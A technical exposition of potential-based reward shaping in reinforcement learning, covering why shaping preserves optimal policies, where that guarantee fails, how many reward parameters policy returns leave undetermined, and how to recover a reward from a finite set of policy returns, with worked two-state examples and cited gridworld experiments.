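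In the two-state environment with R = (1, 0, 0, 2), suppose a designer subtracts 1 from the reward for moving from state 1 to state 0, which makes the reward (1, 0, −1, 2). If y is the visit count of that move, the return changes from 3 − 3y to 3 − 4y, so the policies that never leave state 1 are still the optimal ones. Yet no potential produces this change, and it lowers the return of π00 from 1.5 to 1. The optimal policies stayed the same because leaving state 1 was already a mistake. If the true reward had made leaving slightly better than staying, the same penalty would have reversed the agent's choice.

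The guarantee holds for every Φ, so a bad potential cannot change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, which studies simulated robot tasks. A small vision language model compares pairs of images and labels the one that looks closer to the goal. They then train a model on these labels and use it as the potential. Some labels are wrong, and these errors could teach the agent the wrong task if the trained model were used directly as the reward. When it is used as a potential, they only make it less helpful to the agent.

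### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to lift a weight depends on its starting and ending heights, not on the route between them. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) turned this analogy into mathematics in *Calculus on MDPs*. They treat an environment as a graph, with states as nodes and possible transitions as arrows. In ordinary calculus on graphs, the gradient of Φ along an arrow is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Their version multiplies the first term by the discount factor γ, which gives the shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The return of a trajectory then corresponds to a line integral, which adds up a quantity along a path.

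They call a reward conservative if any two infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return. Telescoping shows that every shaping term is conservative, and they prove that every conservative reward is a shaping term. If all trajectories from s have the same return G(s), then any transition from s to s′ satisfies G(s) = R(s,a,s′) + γG(s′). Rearranging gives R(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ = −G, which is a shaping term.

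There is also a local test, modelled on the curl of a vector field. It compares the discounted rewards of two two-step routes that start in the same state and end in the same state. A shaping reward always gives both routes the same total. In the two-state environment, an agent can get from state 0 back to state 0 by staying twice or by going to state 1 and returning. The change (−0.5c, −1.5c, 1.5c, 0.5c) gives −0.5c − 0.25c = −0.75c for the first route and −1.5c + 0.75c = −0.75c for the second. The reward (1, 0, 0, 2) gives 1.5 for the first and 0 for the second, so it isn't pure shaping. If any two transitions out of the same state can continue to a common next state, as they can here, then a reward that passes the test for all such pairs of routes must be a shaping reward.

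This framework also let Jenner and colleagues strengthen the 1999 converse. The original version assumed that the designer knew nothing about the dynamics, so any state might lead to any other. Designers usually know more. In a grid world, for example, they know that the agent moves only between neighbouring cells, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues showed that shaping is still the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies for all the dynamics that remain possible and all true rewards. This holds if, whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the agent can choose between them by taking different actions in some possible version of the environment.

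Finally, they pick the reward with the smallest sum of squares (in general, a weighted sum) from each family of rewards related by shaping. With equal weights, this rule turns (1, 0, 0, 2) into (0.3, −0.6, −0.9, 1.2). It lowers all four returns by 1.5, because the families in the paper include shaping with a nonzero average.

### Where the cancellation fails

The proof assumed an infinite trajectory and a fixed discount factor γ per step. In many practical tasks, episodes end, and then the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes.

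Suppose that arriving in state 1 ended the episode and that Φ = (0, 1). An agent starting in state 0 would gain 0.5 from shaping if it moved at the first step, 0.25 if it waited one step, and nothing if it never moved. Shaping would therefore favour policies that end the episode early. In the loan picture, the episode ends before the agent has to repay anything. If the agent instead remained in state 1 forever with a task reward of zero, the shaping term would be −0.5 at each later step, and the discounted sum of these penalties would cancel the initial gain.

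The usual remedy is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to Grześ (2017), as do Müller and Kudenko. Bahrpeyma points out that it is stricter than necessary, since the leftover term only has to be independent of the agent's actions.

A time limit causes a related problem. If the episode stops after T steps, the agent can be in any state, and setting the potential to zero in all of them would remove the shaping. The term left over from the final state is at most γᵀ times the largest absolute value of Φ. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, as in a navigation experiment in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026), γᵀ is about 0.04. Shaping can then change the difference between two policies' returns by at most about 8% of the largest absolute value of Φ, which is small but could matter when the policies are nearly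 equal.

The cancellation also depends on exponential discounting, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ. Psychologists often describe people with hyperbolic discounting instead, where a reward after t steps has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first step of delay removes half of the value and the second removes a third of what is left, so no single γ fits. If we shape with γ = 0.5, the terms for s₁ cancel, but those for s₂ add up to (1/4 − 1/3)Φ(s₂), so the change in return depends on where the agent is after two steps.

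Hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent's preferences change over time, so it is harder to say which policy is best. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefit. At the start, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it buys the membership. It then values the rest of the plan at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home without exercising.

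They study agents that fail to anticipate such a change of mind and agents that take it into account. For both, they define shaping as a change of reward that lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s). If every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, such a reward change exists for every Φ and can be computed by working backwards from the end. These agents' behaviour therefore still leaves the reward ambiguous by one number per state. But the reward change has no simple formula and depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer must know them to write down the alternative rewards.

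### Equal returns and unequal learning

Two reward functions that give every policy the same return define the same task. An agent may still learn faster under one of them, because a learning algorithm updates on the rewards of individual steps, long before it has an accurate estimate of any policy's return.

The effect of shaping is well understood for simple learners that keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct an entry after every step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping makes the same corrections as a learner without shaping whose table starts at Φ instead of zero. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s, so the two learners behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the entries within a state. Shaping therefore acts as an initial guess of how good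 each state is. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that this equivalence carries over to neural networks.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested shaping with a neural network. Their agent has to cross a 9 × 9 grid to the opposite corner. The way is blocked by a wall with a single opening in one task and by a line of lava in the other, and the layout changes in every episode. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, while stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or a 5 × 5 patch of the grid around it. It learns with PPO, a common algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic, a second network that estimates the value function.

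They compared the plain task reward with rewards shaped by two potentials. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest open path. They scaled each to equal −1 at the start and set it to zero in terminal states. As a control, they gave some agents a bonus for every step that reduced the straight-line distance, with no penalty for moving away again. This bonus does not come from a potential. They fixed the main comparisons in advance and ran each condition ten times, for a total of 160 runs of three million steps. The table gives the average area under the success curve, which is near 1 if an agent succeeds early and reliably and 0 if it never succeeds.

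| Reward in training | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Bonus for progress | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

The first three rows have the same objective, apart from a constant and the small error from the time limit, yet their results differ a lot. On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the plain reward with both views, though the result was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons, against 0.007 with the smaller view). Without shaping, the agents mostly failed because they never found the opening, and this potential leads straight to it. The straight-line potential does not account for obstacles. Its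 results on the lava task did not differ detectably from those of the plain reward, and it made learning significantly slower on the wall task with the small view.

None of the 20 runs with the progress bonus learned anything, but the bonus had changed the objective. An agent could collect a discounted bonus of about 2, comparable to the return for reaching the goal, by stepping back and forth between two cells.

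The lava task also shows a side effect of the rule for terminal states. The potential is zero in terminal states and negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about +0.5 for a step into lava and at most +0.12 for a step towards the goal. The discounted shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so this makes no difference overall. But early in training, the agent has not yet learned what it loses by dying. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, against 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping.

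On the wall task with the small view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, and their agents moved in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected that the discount was the cause. When the potential is negative, an agent that stands still gets a small positive reward of −(1 − γ)Φ(s) at every step. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out did collect more undiscounted reward (about 2.5 to 2.8) than episodes that reached the goal (about 2.1).

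To test this, they added 1 to the potential in all non-terminal states. The shift lowers the discounted shaping total of every completed episode by exactly 1, so it hardly affects the ranking of policies, but it turns the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that a constant shift of this kind can improve learning with neural networks. In this test the shift did not help, and two of ten runs still never learned. One untested explanation is that the critic now has to estimate V − Φ, while Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid, most of which the agent cannot see. Another is that the training software rescales rewards, which also changes the size of the shaping term. The loop analysis was exploratory, and all the results come from two small tasks and one configuration of PPO, so they are weak evidence of how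 often shaping helps or harms elsewhere.

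## Counting the free variables

Shaping with a zero-average potential gives |S| − 1 independent ways of changing a reward without changing any return. Whether there are other ways depends on how many independent equations the returns give. Skalse and colleagues did half of this count in the proof of Proposition 2 in their 2022 paper on reward hacking, and the other half takes a little more linear algebra.

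### Proposition 2, line by line

According to Proposition 2, the visit-count vectors of all policies lie in an affine subspace with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. A policy has the same number of free probabilities, because the |A| action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The paper's topological argument about proxy rewards depends on these two numbers being equal.

The proof begins with the fact that every policy's counts sum to 1/(1 − γ). The sum at the origin is 0, so all the vectors lie in a flat set that does not contain the origin. The proof uses this fact only in its last line.

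Each policy π gives the equation J(π) = F(π)·R, so there are as many independent equations as linearly independent visit-count vectors. The number of free variables is the number of unknowns minus this rank, and the proof uses that relation to bound the rank. If at least n variables stay free when all the returns are known, then at most |S||A| − n of the visit-count vectors are linearly independent.

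Shaping with zero-average potentials supplies n = |S| − 1. (The proof leaves out one detail that the count needs, namely that different potentials give different reward changes. This holds whenever γ is below 1.) The number of linearly independent visit-count vectors is therefore at most

|S||A| − (|S| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 1) + 1.

The last line subtracts 1 because the span of the vectors has one more dimension than the smallest affine subspace that contains them. This happens whenever that subspace misses the origin. For example, a line in the plane that misses the origin has one dimension, but two different points on it, taken as vectors, span the whole plane. The affine subspace containing the visit counts also misses the origin, so it has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

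In the two-state environment, at least one of the four unknowns is a free variable, so at most three visit-count vectors are linearly independent. The visit-count vectors lie in a plane inside four-dimensional space, which is why a flat drawing could show all of them as a quadrilateral.

### Why the proof gives only a bound

If a family of reward changes leaves every return the same, the reward has at least as many free variables as the family has. There may be more, because changes outside the family could also leave every return the same.

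Suppose an environment has ten states and four actions, and no policy ever reaches two of the states. The proof still holds, and zero-average potentials still give nine independent invisible changes, but nine is only a lower bound. The eight rewards in the unreachable states can each take any value, and the eight reachable states contribute seven more free variables, for a total of 15.

A proof of equality therefore has to use the assumption that every state is reachable, and the shaping argument never uses it. The lemma after Proposition 2 in the 2022 paper does use it and implies equality, but it relies on a theorem from topology. The flow equations give a more elementary proof.

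### Why nothing else is free

There is one flow equation per state, and none of them follows from the others. To check this, weight the equations by a potential and add them up, as before. With all the counts on the left side, the coefficient of the count for (s,a) is

Φ(s) − γ × (average of Φ over the possible next states),

which is the shaping term with its sign reversed. If the equations were dependent, some Φ other than zero would make all these coefficients vanish. But a potential that produces no reward change must be zero when γ is below 1. The flow equations therefore have rank |S|, and their solutions form an affine subspace with |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

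Visit counts are the solutions without negative entries, and a restriction like this can reduce the dimension. For example, x + y = 0 describes a line, but its only solution without negative entries is (0, 0). Finding one policy whose counts are all positive is enough to show that the dimension does not drop here.

The uniform policy, which chooses among all actions with equal probability in every state, has a positive visit count for every state-action pair. Since every state is reachable, some sequence of actions and transitions leads there with positive probability from a possible starting state. The uniform policy follows the same sequence with positive probability, then takes each action in that state with positive probability. Let u be its vector of visit counts. A short enough step from u in any direction that the flow equations allow keeps all entries positive, so it ends at the visit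 counts of another policy.

Taking one short step from u along each of |S|(|A| − 1) independent directions of this kind gives, together with u, |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 visit-count vectors. If a weighted sum of these vectors is zero, the weights must add up to zero, because all the vectors have the same total. The copies of u then cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the steps. Since the steps are independent, each of their weights is zero, and so is the weight of u. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and their number is the maximum Proposition 2 allows.

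In the two-state environment, u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The flow equations allow moves from u in the directions (−2, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, −2), and steps of size 0.1 give (0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3). The first of these two vectors comes from a policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 in state 0 and 0.6/1.1 = 6/11 in state 1. The two vectors and u are linearly independent, so the rank is 3 and exactly one variable is free.

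In general, the returns leave exactly |S| − 1 free variables. The changes to a state-action reward that leave all returns the same form a space of this dimension. Potential shaping with a zero average is a subspace of the same dimension, so every such change is potential shaping with a zero average.

The transition probabilities and the start distribution determine which directions are free, but not how many. The fraction of the reward's dimensions that are free is (|S| − 1)/(|S||A|), slightly less than 1/|A|. In an environment with many states and only two actions, the returns therefore do not determine almost half of the dimensions.

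### Finding the potential

The counting argument proves that every invisible change comes from a potential, but it doesn't construct the potential. The following argument constructs it. Let D be a change that leaves every return the same. If we treat D as a reward function, every policy has a return of 0 under it. Let V and Q be the values of the uniform policy under D.

Suppose some action had a positive advantage in some state. Consider a policy that always takes this action in that state and behaves like the uniform policy everywhere else. It still reaches the state with positive probability and gains by taking the action there, so its return is above 0. This contradicts the assumption about D, so no advantage is positive. The advantages in each state average zero under the uniform policy, so none of them can be negative either. Therefore Q(s,a) = V(s) for every action, and the Bellman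 equation for Q becomes

D(s,a) = V(s) − γ × (average of V over the possible next states).

This is shaping with Φ = −V. The average of V over the start distribution is the uniform policy's return, which is 0, so Φ also averages 0.

For D = (−1, −3, 3, 1), the uniform policy earns an average of −2 per step in state 0 and 2 in state 1. The average value of the next state is 0 from both states, so V(0) = −2 and V(1) = 2. The potential is therefore (2, −2), the same one that produced this change earlier.

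This also gives a quick test of whether two rewards are indistinguishable, without comparing the returns of all policies. We compute the value function V of the uniform policy for the difference between the rewards, then check that the equation above holds for every state and action and that V averages zero over the initial state distribution.

### Infinite state spaces

A robot's state may consist of positions and speeds, which can take infinitely many values. Its reward function then has infinitely many unknowns, and there are infinitely many independent potentials, so subtracting one count from the other is meaningless. The argument from advantages still works because it only rearranges the Bellman equation.

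An appendix to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, carries it out for Borel spaces, a very broad class that includes finite sets and ordinary continuous spaces. The problems there end after a fixed number of steps T, without discounting, and the bounded reward function may differ from step to step. Under these conditions, a reward change gives every action an advantage of zero under every policy exactly when it has the form

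ψₜ(s) − (average of ψₜ₊₁ over the possible next states),

where ψ is a bounded function of the state for each step and is zero after the last step. The function ψ is the value function that every policy has under the change, and it corresponds to −Φ.

The appendix's main theorem is about behaviour instead of returns. It assumes an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. A reward change preserves the probabilities of the expert's trajectories exactly when it is shaping plus a change that affects only situations the expert meets with probability zero. Since every such expert uses all available actions, the set of these situations is the same for every reward.

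Something similar holds for returns, but fewer changes go undetected. Suppose the actions are steering angles between 0 and 90 degrees, and someone changes the reward for steering at exactly 30 degrees. An expert who randomises over the whole range chooses exactly 30 degrees with probability zero, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the change, but a policy that always steers at 30 degrees gets a different return. However, if the starting position has a continuous distribution, changing only the first-step rewards at one exact starting position doesn't affect any policy's return. The exceptions for returns are therefore limited to situations that every policy meets with probability zero.

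### One relation among four returns

Four deterministic policies with three independent visit-count vectors must satisfy one linear relation. We have already seen it solved for π10. In a more symmetrical form, it is

J(π00) + J(π11) = 1.5 J(π01) + 0.5 J(π10).

For the reward (1, 0, 0, 2), both sides are 4.5. There is no other independent relation, because the count vectors of π00, π01 and π11 are linearly independent. Of these three policies, only π00 ever moves from state 1 to state 0 and only π11 ever moves from state 0 to state 1, so a weighted sum of the three vectors can be zero only if π00 and π11 have weight zero. Only π01's vector then remains in the sum, and it is nonzero, so its weight must be zero too.

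The relation can be seen in the drawing of the quadrilateral, where the midpoint between π00 and π11 lies on the other diagonal, a quarter of the way from π01 to π10. The return changes linearly across the drawing, so its values at three corners determine its value at the fourth. Again, if three of the returns are equal, the fourth must equal them too.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same obstacle while studying a different question, which tasks a designer can express with a reward function. In one of its tasks, also with two states and two actions, every deterministic policy is acceptable except the one that always takes the second action. No reward function can give the three acceptable policies equal returns and the fourth a lower return.

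The task becomes possible if the acceptable policies only need returns above some threshold and the fourth policy, π11, needs a return below it. In this environment, rewarding each use of action 0 with 1 gives returns of 2 for π00, 1 for π01 and π10, and 0 for π11. Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the acceptable policies from π11.

### Orderings that no reward can produce

In the best-known example from Abel and colleagues, the agent should take different actions in the two states, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. They call it the XOR case, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". The good policies, π01 and π10, should both have higher returns than π00 and π11.

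The two good policies cannot both do better than both bad ones. The weights on each side of the relation among the returns add up to 2, so the right side would then be larger than the left.

Abel and colleagues argue from optimal actions instead. Whether an action is optimal in one state does not depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other. If π01 and π10 are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so π00 and π11 are optimal too.

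They add that the XOR task remains impossible for every choice of transition probabilities and every discount factor. If every policy visits both states, the four policies are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, with the good policies at opposite corners. Where the diagonals cross, the return is a weighted average of the two good returns and also of the two bad ones, so the good returns cannot both be higher than the bad ones. If some policy never visits one of the states, a good and a bad policy have the same counts and therefore equal returns. For instance, this happens to π00 and π01 if the agent starts in state 0 and action 0 keeps it there.

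The same problem arises for single trajectories. Suppose the agent acts once in state 0 and then once in state 1. The two trajectories that take different actions in the two states have returns R(0,0) + γR(1,1) and R(0,1) + γR(1,0). The two that repeat the same action have returns R(0,0) + γR(1,0) and R(0,1) + γR(1,1). Both pairs have the same sum, so the returns in the first pair can't both be higher than both returns in the second.

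All these impossibility results assume that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. A reward that also depended on the agent's earlier actions could be higher when the agent chose differently the second time. But it would not be a reward function of the original MDP unless the designer added the earlier action to the state.

XOR is one of several orderings that no reward function can produce. There are 24 ways to rank four policies without ties. Reversing the sign of the reward reverses the ranking, so it is enough to study the 12 rankings with π00 below π11. Skalse and colleagues report that a reward function can produce only six of them. The relation rules out the other six.

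Four of the excluded rankings put π00 and π11 both above or both below the other two policies, which the equal weights on the two sides forbid. The other two are

π01 < π00 < π10 < π11

π00 < π10 < π11 < π01.

The two rankings fail because π01 has three times the weight of π10. Adding a constant to every reward does not affect the ranking, so for the ranking that starts with π01, we can choose a constant that makes J(π01) = 0. All the other returns are then positive, and the relation becomes J(π00) + J(π11) = 0.5 J(π10). This is impossible because J(π11) is already larger than J(π10). The other ranking is the mirror image and fails for the same reason.

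The number of relations grows quickly in larger environments. Ten states and four actions give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies but only 31 independent equations, so their returns satisfy 1,048,545 independent linear relations. These are too many to check a ranking against by hand, but Abel and colleagues show how to check it with linear programming. The unknowns are the rewards, and each comparison of two policies is a linear inequality with their visit counts as coefficients. Requiring a small margin for each strict comparison rules out a reward of zero everywhere. The program either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of comparisons. A ranking of all deterministic policies can still require about a million comparisons in this environment.

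### Other environments and other rewards

The table gives the count for this environment of ten states and four actions and for several variants. The last row is a separate example with a single state.

| Variant | Unknown rewards | Independent equations | Free variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten states reachable | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Two states unreachable | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Reward also depends on the next state | 400 | 31 | 369 |
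| One state terminal | 36 | 28 | 8 |
| Separate rewards for each of five steps | 200 | 151 | 49 |
| Five states with only two actions | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Reward depends on the state alone | 10 | 1 to 10 | 0 to 9 |
| One state, four actions | 4 | 4 | 0 |

**Unreachable states.** If only k of the |S| states are reachable, they form a smaller environment, because no action leads from a reachable state to an unreachable one. That environment has k − 1 free variables. The |A| rewards in each unreachable state are also free, so the total is k − 1 + (|S| − k)|A|.

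**Rewards that depend on the next state.** Each state-action pair now has |S| rewards, and only their average matters, so next-state redistribution contributes |S| − 1 free variables per pair, or 360 in this example. The averages are ordinary state-action rewards and add the usual nine. In general, the total is

|S||A|(|S| − 1) + (|S| − 1) = (|S| − 1)(|S||A| + 1).

In the two-state environment, the formula gives 1 × 5 = 5 free variables. Four are rewards for transitions that never happen, and the other is the shaping direction. Skalse and Abate point out that earlier analyses of inverse reinforcement learning, such as those by Ng and Russell (2000) and Cao and colleagues (2021), left the next state out of the reward and so missed this additional structure.

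Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and the agent collects no reward afterwards. The unknowns are then the rewards in the non-terminal states, and the potential must be zero in the terminal state. With N non-terminal states, N − 1 variables are free.

Some policies end the episode sooner than others, so the visit counts no longer have a fixed total. This breaks the part of the 2022 proof that relies on a fixed total, but the flow equations can replace it. The origin cannot satisfy them, because the agent has to start somewhere. If every policy is certain to reach a terminal state eventually, the count of free variables holds even at γ = 1.

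If the agent instead stays in the final state forever and collects unknown rewards there, that state counts like any other. The returns then leave nine variables free, not eight.

When episodes have a fixed number of steps and the reward may differ from step to step, as in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, we can treat each combination of step and state as its own state. Five steps and ten states give 50 combinations. Because the episode ends after the fifth step, the rule for terminal states applies, and it gives 50 − 1 = 49 free variables if every state is possible at every step.

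If some states have fewer actions than others, there are fewer unknown rewards but the same number of potentials, so the number of free variables remains |S| − 1. A state with a single action adds one unknown reward but no independent equation.

If the reward depends only on the state, a shaping term can be added only if it is the same for every action in a state. This requires the average potential of the next state not to depend on the action, so the number of free variables depends on the transitions. In the two-state environment, the agent can choose either state next. The potential must therefore be equal in both states, and since it averages zero, it must be zero. The returns then determine the reward completely. If actions have no effect on the transitions, all policies have the same return, so there is only one equation and |S| − 1 variables are free.

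If every action has only one possible outcome, we can count the free variables by linking any two states that the agent can choose between from some state. Linked states must have equal potential, so the number of free variables is the number of separate linked groups minus 1.

Suppose, for example, that an agent in a ring of ten rooms, numbered 0 to 9, must move one room left or right at every step. From an even-numbered room it can reach two odd-numbered rooms, and from an odd-numbered room two even-numbered ones. The rooms therefore form two groups, and one variable is free. With a uniform start, adding 1 to the reward in every even room and subtracting 1 in every odd room doesn't change any return, because the agent alternates between even and odd rooms whatever it does. If the agent could also stay where it is, the groups would merge and the returns would determine the reward.

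The same principle applies when a designer restricts the reward to a family, such as weighted sums of a few chosen features. Only shaping directions within the family leave free variables. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to train policies that do well under the worst reward in a set of plausible ones. Many rewards in such a set differ only by shaping, so a search for the worst one can waste computation moving between them. To avoid this, Liu, Summa and colleagues keep one reward from each group that differs only by shaping. They prove that this lowers the dimension of the set by at least the number of independent shaping directions it contains.

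With one state, |S| − 1 is zero, so the returns determine the reward exactly. A policy that always takes action a has return R(a)/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ gives R(a). Liu and colleagues find one redundant direction in this case because they treat two rewards as equivalent when their returns differ by the same constant for every policy. Exact returns would distinguish those two rewards.

They also mention that an extra start state with potential zero removes such constants. There are then two states, so exactly one variable is free even when the returns are exact. If the start state offers one action that leads to the original state, one can add γc to that action's reward and subtract (1 − γ)c from every reward in the original state. The later losses total γc after discounting, which cancels the initial gain under every policy.

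## Computing a reward from finitely many policy returns

Only |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 of the equations are independent, so the returns of that many well-chosen policies determine the returns of all the others. We can choose these policies so that each return after the first gives one new number, and then compute a reward from these numbers with a short calculation.

### Changing one action at a time

The construction starts with a base policy that reaches every state. Each new policy always takes a fixed action in one state and otherwise behaves like the base. There is one such policy for every state and every action except one that the base already uses in that state. This gives |A| − 1 new policies per state, and |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 policies including the base.

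In the two-state environment, suppose the base policy is π01, which never leaves its starting state. Changing its action in state 0 gives π11, and changing its action in state 1 gives π00. With ten states and four actions, the procedure uses 31 policies, but an arbitrary set of 31 might not work. For example, if they all took the same action in some state, their returns would contain no information about the other three actions there.

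A deterministic base does not always exist. If the agent starts at a fork and can never return to it, a deterministic policy reaches only one of the two branches. A policy that randomises over all actions reaches every state, so it can always serve as the base.

### The performance difference lemma

A standard formula relates the returns of two policies to the advantages of one of them. Let A(s,a) be the advantage of action a in state s under the base policy π. For any other policy π′,

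J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛₐ F(π′)[s,a] × A(s,a).

The advantages come from the old policy and the visit counts from the new one.

Potential shaping gives a quick derivation. Let V be the value function of π, and shape the reward with V as the potential. The new reward is

R(s,a) + γ × (average of V over the possible next states) − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a).

Shaping lowers every policy's return by the average of the potential over the start distribution. For the potential V, this average is J(π), so π′ has return J(π′) − J(π) under the reward A. This return also equals the dot product F(π′)·A, which proves the formula.

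It is known as the performance difference lemma. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) attributes it to Kakade and Langford (2002) and proves it with the same telescoping sum that makes potentials cancel. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists their paper among the first references for the discounted case. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) derives the lemma from the Bellman and flow equations, and its proof also covers a π′ that changes over time. Papers that scale the visit counts to sum to 1 put a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in front of the sum, as in *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

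Now suppose that π′ differs from the base only by always taking action a in state s. In all other states it uses the base's own action probabilities, under which the advantages average zero. Only one term of the sum remains:

J(π′) − J(π) = w(s) × A(s,a),

where w(s) is the discounted number of times the new policy visits state s. This number does not depend on the reward. It is positive because the two policies behave identically until the agent first arrives in s, and the base reaches s. Dividing the change in return by w(s) therefore gives the advantage.

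With the true reward (1, 0, 0, 2), the returns are 3 for π01, 3 for π11 and 1.5 for π00.

| New policy | Changed state | Its visits to that state | Change in return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| π00 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |

The second advantage is easy to check. An agent that stays in state 1 forever collects 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. If it leaves, it gets 0 for the move and then 2 for staying in state 0, which is discounted to 1 because of the delay, so leaving lowers its return by 3.

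The divisor must be the new policy's average number of visits. The base policy visits state 1 once on average, but π00 visits it only half as often because it leaves immediately. Dividing by the base policy's count would give −1.5 instead of −3.

We can find the advantages of the skipped actions without evaluating more policies. If the base policy is deterministic, the skipped action in each state is the one the policy always takes there, so that action's advantage is zero. If the base policy randomises, we can calculate the skipped action's advantage from the others, because the advantages in each state average to zero under the base policy.

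### From advantages to a reward

The following reward gives every policy the correct return:

R̂(s,a) = A(s,a) + (1 − γ) J(π).

The return of any policy π′ under R̂ has two parts. By the lemma, the advantages contribute J(π′) − J(π). The constant (1 − γ) J(π) contributes J(π), because the total visit count is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. The two parts add up to J(π′).

In the example, the constant is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The advantages in the usual order are (0, 0, −3, 0), so the recovered reward R̂ is (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5). It differs from the true reward by (0.5, 1.5, −1.5, −0.5), which is shaping with Φ = (−1, 1). R̂ also gives the correct return for π10, which we did not use to recover it. π10 uses each of the two moves once on average, so its return under R̂ is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

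The procedure also describes the whole family of rewards with these returns. The returns determine the base's advantages but not its value function V, only the average of V over the start distribution, which is J(π). Every choice of V with this average gives a member of the family,

R(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the possible next states),

and every member has this form. Choosing |S| values with a fixed average leaves |S| − 1 of them free, as expected. The recovered reward R̂ is the member for which V equals J(π) in every state. The true reward has V = (2, 4), and inserting these values into the formula gives (1, 0, 0, 2) again.

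A different base usually leads to a different member. With π00 as the base, the same steps give (0.75, −0.75, 0.75, 2.25), which also has returns of 1.5, 3, 0 and 3.

### Errors in the measured returns

In practice, returns are averages over a limited number of runs, so they contain errors. The error in an advantage is

(error in J(π′) − error in J(π)) / w(s).

In the example, w(s) is 0.5 for both changes. If the measured return of π00 is too high by 0.1, the advantage of leaving state 1 is therefore too high by 0.2. Errors can grow further when the recovered reward predicts other returns. The prediction for π10 is

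2 J(π00) + 2 J(π11) − 3 J(π01).

If the three measurements have independent errors of the same typical size, the prediction's typical error is √(4 + 4 + 9) ≈ 4.1 times that size.

Errors in the returns matter more for states that the new policy rarely visits. Suppose the agent starts in state 1 only 1% of the time. With π01 as the base, π00 then visits state 1 only 0.01 times on average, so an error of 0.1 in the return of π00 changes the computed advantage of leaving state 1 by 10. The policy π10 leaves state 1 about 0.67 times per run, so its predicted return is off by about 6.7, even though no policy in this environment can earn more than 4 from any starting state.

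Using π11 as the base avoids this problem. Under π11 the agent goes straight to state 1. Changing its action there gives π10, which visits state 1 about 0.67 times, so an error of 0.1 in the return of π10 changes the advantage by only about 0.15. If single runs are equally noisy, matching this accuracy with the first base would take about 4,500 times as many runs, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

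Sometimes no base helps, because every policy's count for some state is small. If the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the state and γ = 0.5, that count is at most 2/1024, or about 0.002. An error of 0.01 in one return then changes an advantage by at least 5. This hardly affects predictions in the same environment, because no policy visits the state often. But the recovered reward for that state may be far from every reward that fits the exact returns.

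### Using more policies than necessary

The one-change procedure cannot detect a bad measurement, because for any |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 numbers there is a reward that fits them exactly. Measuring more policies makes errors detectable, since the extra returns must satisfy linear relations. Least squares then gives a reward that minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured returns.

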